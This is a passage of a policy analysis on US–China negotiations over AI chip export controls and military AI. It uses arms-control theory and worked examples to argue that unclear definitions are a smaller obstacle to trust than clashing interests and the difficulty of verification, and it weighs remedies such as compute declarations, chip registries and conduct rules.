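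The order defines "superintelligence" using the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. That definition includes spam filters and programs that recommend videos. In the technology industry, the term usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field.

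An agreement to restrict "super intelligence" could therefore cover nearly all AI software or nothing that yet exists, depending on which meaning the negotiators intended. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), written on 6 December, still gives the borrowed definition and reports that departments use both names on their websites.

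The change in terminology has not affected the chip limits. BIS announced its November rule as a measure on "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", but the rule still identifies them by their classification and total processing performance. Exporters can therefore ignore the new term, but diplomats have to rely on it because the dialogue has no technical parameters.

### The Shenzhen summit

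BIS filed the remote-access rule, which Bessent's department had helped write, on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule restricted access that Chinese companies valued highly, ten days after both governments had extended the truce. Even if the Busan pledge against major escalation still applied, the two sides had never settled whether a rule like this would break it. The leaders still agreed at their meeting to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

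Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance interprets this as the definition of superintelligence in its summary and as the definition of "minimum" in its full report. On either reading, the leaders agreed that some safeguards were desirable but did not name any.

Bessent was more specific about another understanding, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. Both accounts come from American interviews, and the remarks by Xi that BigGo Finance quotes are about the stability of the wider relationship. The understanding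 is therefore weaker evidence of an agreed limit than the Lima commitment, which both governments published.

Bessent said Trump had taken "a very firm line" on chips and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

### What counts as a "major military operation"

Bessent described the military understanding in three ways in the same interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first wording would cover even a decision to move fuel between depots, while the last might cover only the start of a war.

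Even the narrowest version leaves difficult cases:

- A ship's defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because the crew would have only seconds to react. An officer switched the system on hours earlier.
- An AI system selects 1,000 targets for an air campaign, and an officer spends 20 seconds approving each. The officer finishes in about five and a half hours and is "involved" in every strike, but has little chance to spot a mistake.
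- AI agents disable a power network without any troops moving. The effects could be as serious as those of an air raid.
- Hundreds of drones close a port by turning away one ship at a time. No single action is major, but the result is a blockade.

The word "involved" is as vague as "major". American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets commanders decide what is appropriate. China has supported a ban on unacceptable autonomous weapons at the United Nations, but its definition covers only weapons that hardly any army would want, because they must be lethal, operate without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately and evolve beyond human expectations.

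Either government could therefore interpret the Shenzhen understanding to fit its existing policy and change nothing. A usable limit would name specific acts, as the Lima commitment did. The two governments could start by agreeing that no AI system may order a first strike on the other's territory, satellites or nuclear command network unless a named officer has approved that strike. Compliance would still be hard to verify, but both governments would know what counted as a breach.

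### China's objection about national security

China maintains that the United States "overstretches" the concept of national security and abuses export controls. Its commerce ministry called the 50 per cent rule another typical example. China argues that the restricted goods mostly have civilian uses, that the rules reach companies in other countries, and that their real purpose is to hold back China's development.

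Much in the American record supports this. The chips that BIS restricts also have civilian uses, such as ranking videos, its foreign direct product rule applies to factories in Taiwan, and Jake Sullivan said openly that the aim was to keep as large a lead as possible. The H20 bargain is a fourth reason for suspicion, because a government that considers a sale dangerous should be slow to allow it in exchange for magnets. The United States replies that military-civil fusion makes civilian and military buyers hard to separate. That may justify a broad control, but it doesn't explain why officials would relax the control during trade talks.

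China's own controls are open to the same criticism. Rare earths and graphite go mainly into civilian products, and the October 2025 rules extended to foreign companies through a 0.1 per cent threshold. The category "AI with potential military uses" could include almost any capable model, and Beijing criticises Washington for using categories of this kind. Greer called the October measures a "global supply-chain power grab", and China has made a very similar accusation against the United States.

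China has also used its security controls to bargain. In *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, trade ministry researcher Zhou Mi says the controls protect national security and help prevent instability abroad. He also presents their suspension as a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". A control could serve both security and bargaining if officials judged that suspending it for a few months carried little risk, but the official announcement includes no such assessment.

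China kept its ban on dual-use exports to American military users when it suspended the wider ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Its claim of a security purpose is more credible for the ban it kept, because that ban applies only to military buyers or uses and has stayed in force while trade talks continued. By the same standard, the American controls on military users are easier to justify on security grounds than the 50 per cent rule, which Washington has now suspended twice. If Beijing applied its objection consistently, it would accept such narrow controls from both governments and stop claiming authority over foreign magnets that contain a trace of Chinese metal.

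## Does the lack of definitions block trust?

One explanation for the lack of an agreed limit on AI chips is that nobody can say for long what counts as an "advanced" chip or a "military" use. The argument has four premises:

1. A negotiated boundary needs terms that both governments can apply with the same result.
2. Emerging dual-use technology doesn't supply stable terms.
3. Each government can therefore widen the limit, or evade it, without plainly breaking its word.
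4. Each expects the other to do this, so neither trusts the other's promise.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. The Tsinghua researchers come close to the first premise, since they want the two governments to identify red lines acceptable to both. Triolo supports the second and much of the third. He writes that the meaning of "advanced" technology was "never clearly established" and that American officials moved the boundary as products changed. China's commerce ministry makes the related complaint that Washington overstretches the concept of national security.

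Of the Americans, McGuire comes closest to the fourth premise. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expects that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". But he doesn't blame the wording, and he thinks Beijing will change its position only under pressure from export controls. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) is more hopeful and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

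Triolo's own remedy also weakens the second premise. He wants a standing group of technical advisers and regular updates to the thresholds, which would be pointless if the technology could never be defined in usable terms. American and Chinese engineers would already calculate the same total processing performance for an H200, but they can't calculate whether its owner will use it to rank videos or simulate a warhead.

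### Enough inspection, but not too much

A government doesn't have to trust a promise if it can see whether the other side is keeping it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from this point. Arming is expensive, so two rivals can usually both gain from agreeing to do less of it. The paper models a deal between one state that could arm in secret and another that could respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own.

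For a deal to work, monitoring must make cheating risky enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learnt. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could look closely enough to deter it.

In practice, inspectors also see things they did not come to inspect. Iraq obstructed weapons inspections in the 1990s even after it had suspended its banned programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count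 from outside the shipyard.

For AI chips, this means that a deal is still possible when the line between civilian and military use is blurred, but it requires more inspection. The deal fails if that much inspection reveals too many other secrets.

### A bargain that fails

An invented example, based on a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, shows how this can happen. The United States agrees to sell China chips for civilian data centres, and China promises not to use them for a secret military project. The deal is worth 20 points to China and 12 to the United States. Attempting the project would reduce China's payoff by 2 points, but it would have a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would be worth 50 points.

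The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8 points. China loses the 20-point deal if the project succeeds, because the results then become obvious, or if the United States proves a violation before that. If *d* is the chance of such proof, then:

Expected loss from cheating = 20 × (0.2 + 0.8*d*) = 4 + 16*d*

Cheating doesn't pay if this loss is at least 8 points, so *d* must be at least 25 per cent.

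| Where the military work takes place | Chance of proof | Expected loss | Expected gain | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, recognisable military site | 60% | 13.6 | 8 | No |
| A commercial data centre, among ordinary work | 10% | 5.6 | 8 | Yes |

In the second case, the United States expects China to cheat, so it refuses a deal that would benefit both countries if China kept its word.

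Punishing China on suspicion alone doesn't help. Suppose the commercial site looks suspicious 50 per cent of the time when China is honest and 60 per cent of the time when it is cheating. If the United States ends sales whenever it is suspicious, an honest China expects to lose 10 points and a cheating one 13.6. Cheating therefore adds only 3.6 points to the expected loss, which is less than the 8 points China gains by cheating. An honest China also loses its chips half the time.

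Inspections could raise the chance of proving cheating above 10 per cent. But suppose each extra percentage point also gives the United States information worth half a point if it breaks the deal. The United States would then keep its side only while the chance of proof was no higher than 34 per cent. Deterring cheating takes at least 25 per cent, so any level of inspection that put the chance between 25 and 34 per cent would work. If the same machines also run intelligence work, each extra point might reveal twice as much. The United States would then keep its side only up to 22 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating, so no level of inspection would work.

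A perfect definition of "military project" would change none of these figures, because the United States still couldn't see how the chips were being used. But a vague definition could make violations harder to prove. At the recognisable military site, where the chance of proof was 60 per cent, China might be able to argue that two thirds of the violations were permitted work. The chance of proof would then fall to 20 per cent, and China could expect to gain from cheating there too.

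### Which technologies states have limited

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) test a similar idea on 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can tell each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Wide use matters because an inspector who visits one site may learn about many other things.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
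|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from the 1970s: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. A technology that is hard to define when new may therefore become easier to define as it matures.

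By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it wasn't a weapon but struggled to prove it. More precise wording would have done little to settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how the Shuttle might be used.

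Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to face "insurmountable challenges" for the same reasons. But their data leave out components such as microprocessors, so they don't test this for chips. Vaynman and Volpe say most of the technologies they excluded are hard to tell apart and widely used, and that no international agreements limit them. But they add that governments had little to gain from limiting them in the first place.

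Large data centres are also easier to find than software. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places computing power between a missile silo, which is visible and has one purpose, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Outsiders can see a data centre's buildings and power supply, but not whether it is training a model for shopping or for military planning.

### Promises that a shift in power undoes

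Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains a problem that would remain even with perfect inspection. War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both countries prefer to fighting. But no higher authority enforces the settlement. If one country will be stronger next year, it can demand better terms then, whatever it promises today. The declining country may therefore prefer to fight now, even though neither has misread the other's motives.

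In Fearon's model, even a small shift in power can lead to war. Suppose the rising country's chance of winning a war increases from 40 to 50 per cent, and both countries value each year at 90 per cent of the one before. The declining country then prefers to fight immediately unless the harm it would suffer from war exceeds half the value of everything in dispute. This extreme result assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently. Export controls are a milder equivalent of fighting, in which a country restricts a rival's technology before the rival catches up.

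The problem is worse when countries bargain over something that itself brings power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more. Similarly, if the United States sold China a million of its best chips in return for limits on military AI, China would then have more computing power and less reason to keep the limits, however precisely they were defined.

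But chips are easier to bargain over than islands because they can be transferred in small batches. Fearon notes that this kind of bargain leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in power. *War as a Commitment Problem* likewise identifies large, rapid shifts in power as the common cause of several such failures. A government can sell chips 10,000 at a time and stop if the buyer breaks its promise. It can't transfer a model's weights gradually in this way, since one copy contains the whole model.

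Debs and Monteiro, as summarised by Political Violence at a Glance, find that a power shift caused by military investment won't lead to war if rivals can fully observe the investment, because they can deter the investment in advance. Clear definitions can therefore help build trust by making it easier for each government to recognise a military build-up. But definitions alone aren't enough if a new data centre would look the same whether its purpose was military or civilian.

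### Limits that worked

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members include the United States, Russia and China, defines the dual-use goods it controls largely by numerical limits. One entry covers aluminium alloys above a set strength in tubes or solid cylinders more than 75 millimetres across, because builders of uranium centrifuges can use them. The United States and China already apply the same technical limits to a long list of ordinary industrial goods, so some dual-use technology does have shared definitions.

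Even when an item exceeds the limits in the same entry, its purpose can be unclear. Before the 2003 war, Iraq tried to buy strong aluminium tubes 81 millimetres across. They were clearly over the limit, but American agencies disagreed about whether they were for centrifuges or artillery rockets. After the invasion, investigators concluded that they were for rockets. Controlling centrifuge materials has also been easier than controlling chips under an agreement would be, because the materials change slowly and the list's members mainly restrict sales to other countries, not to one another.

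Countries have also agreed to numerical limits on their own weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set total tonnages for battleships but left cruisers of up to 10,000 tons outside those totals. The great powers then built cruisers up to that size, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below a threshold. They responded in 1930 with a treaty that limited cruisers too. The system ended after Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States and withdrew. Clearer wording could not have settled that dispute, because it was about power.

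Exact numbers don't prevent disputes about facts, either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile that could fly further than 500 kilometres, which Russia denied.

Other agreements have lasted without settling their central terms. In 1979 the United States said in English that it "acknowledges" China's position that Taiwan is part of China, but the Chinese text used a word closer to "recognises". The two governments have kept diplomatic relations since without resolving the difference. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, doesn't say where space begins.

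Governments can also reach an agreement without sharing a purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, served some supporters who wanted disarmament, others who wanted stability and others who wanted military advantage. By the same reasoning, Washington could accept a chip limit to protect its lead while Beijing accepted it to protect Huawei.

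The first premise is therefore too strong. Ambiguity can help when both governments prefer to avoid a question and nobody has to answer it every day. It helps a company much less if it has 2,000 chips in a warehouse and needs to know whether it may ship them. An agreement on chips could leave its broader purpose vague, but it would need exact limits for exporters.

### Other explanations for the distrust

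| Explanation | What it predicts that the argument from definitions does not |
|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | No deal even on terms that are clear and easy to check |
| Changes in US policy | Distrust even where a product clearly meets the rules |
| Domestic politics | Demands for proof that rise whenever the other side meets them |
| China's wish for independence | Refusal of chips that the United States clearly permits |

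The argument from conflict of interest is that two countries can't both have the largest possible lead. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues more broadly that the opposing aims of the United States and its rivals "make meaningful arms control impossible". According to a more cautious essay from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, questions of enforcement matter only if both sides are open to a deal.

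Rivals have reached arms control agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones, as an analysis in War on the Rocks notes, which counts against Trachtenberg's stronger claim. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but find it hard to act together because they value AI for competition. That would explain why they can discuss incidents but not Blackwell chips.

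Changes in US policy best explain the distrust over the H20. The chip was plainly below the published limit, so if unclear terms were the main problem, it should have been one of the safest for a Chinese company to order. Washington introduced the vague bandwidth test only when it set that clear rule aside.

Domestic politics can prevent a deal even when the technical gap is small. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar fights over AI, with "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

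Beijing is also divided. Lizzi Lee, writing for DigiChina, describes security officials who want American chips to be only a stopgap, and others who put the growth of China's AI industry first. This disagreement partly determines whether China admits or refuses each shipment of H200s.

China's wish for independence fits the events of 2026 particularly well. In the 2024 AI talks, Chinese officials strongly objected to the chip controls, according to Geopolitechs. Two years later, Xi and Trump met in Beijing without discussing the controls. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's growing self-sufficiency, which has made winning relief less urgent. China has since kept most licensed H200s off the mainland, although the chips' specifications and legal status under US law are clear.

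The US and China already describe advanced chips in similar terms. The US controls on chip factories cover logic chips at 16/14 nanometres and below, and China's suspended rare-earth rules single out logic chips at 14 nanometres and below. This shared measure has not led to an agreement, which suggests that definitions are a smaller obstacle than the other four. Definitions matter more for military uses of AI, where the two governments have no shared measure and no way to see what the other is doing.

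### Limits on total computing power

Daley proposes that the two countries declare any AI training run above an agreed amount of computation before it starts. Data centre operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each government warning of the other's largest projects without capping them. It would not require either government to decide whether a model was civilian or military.

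The main objection to such a threshold is that it becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. The AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights would have had the same problem. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a run of 10²⁶ operations would achieve what had once taken 8 × 10²⁶. Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep up, but the agreement would then cover more companies and require more inspection. Models can also gain abilities from extra computation after training, which the threshold would not count.

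Records of computing use also reveal secrets, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Better AI tools would help inspectors detect cheating, but also infer more from the same records. A government might then release less data, which would make its rival more suspicious and inclined to demand more access. Daley wants the joint body to test in advance how much each kind of record reveals. He also concedes that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to give any warning.

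### Chip registries and location checks

A registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip, and inspectors could check it without learning what the chips compute. If a data centre had registered 10,000 chips and secretly moved 500 of them, an inspector who checked 60 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the registry would give a lot of transparency for little loss of security.

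Location checks can do part of this remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key that other chips don't have. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because the network may be busy.

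The monitoring that the Chip Security Act would require could make diversion harder, but it would do little for mutual trust, because only the United States would receive the information. A registry that both governments could rely on would also have to include Huawei's chips and American data centres. Even then, it would show where each chip was but not what it was being used for.

### Rules on conduct

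Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments may do better to restrict how countries use AI than what they possess. An agreement not to attack hospitals or power networks with AI wouldn't need a definition of an advanced chip. Each government could keep its data centres closed to inspectors and judge the other by its actions. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a government could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. It would also have to work out who was responsible, which is often difficult with cyberattacks.

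The American proposal for incident alerts takes a similar approach, but rules on conduct need definitions too, and the proposal leaves "incident" undefined. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A short list of events that always require a call would help, such as an AI system entering the other country's power network. Unlike a chip threshold, this list wouldn't need revising whenever Nvidia released a new product.

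### Talks that leave export controls out

MacCarthy and Schonander want safety talks kept apart from export controls, and they think neither government should make its own precautions depend on the other's. They see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model because each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control. Such an arrangement needs little trust, since neither side loses much if the other ignores it.

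The September 2026 talks followed this approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip controls out when Bessent presented the alert proposal in New York. This lets specialists discuss a shared danger without first settling the chip dispute, but it leaves that dispute unresolved.

Critics doubt that governments can keep the subjects apart. McGuire also wants separate talks, but he would tighten export controls at the same time. According to Domino Theory, he thinks a larger American lead would let Washington develop the AI rules it prefers and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic argues that a lead would also reduce the pressure on companies to release models before they are safe. Triolo replies that openly trying to hold China back will make technical cooperation harder.

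The Shenzhen summit was held on the day the remote-access rule took effect, which suggests that talks can go ahead despite a new control, at least when they require little of either government.
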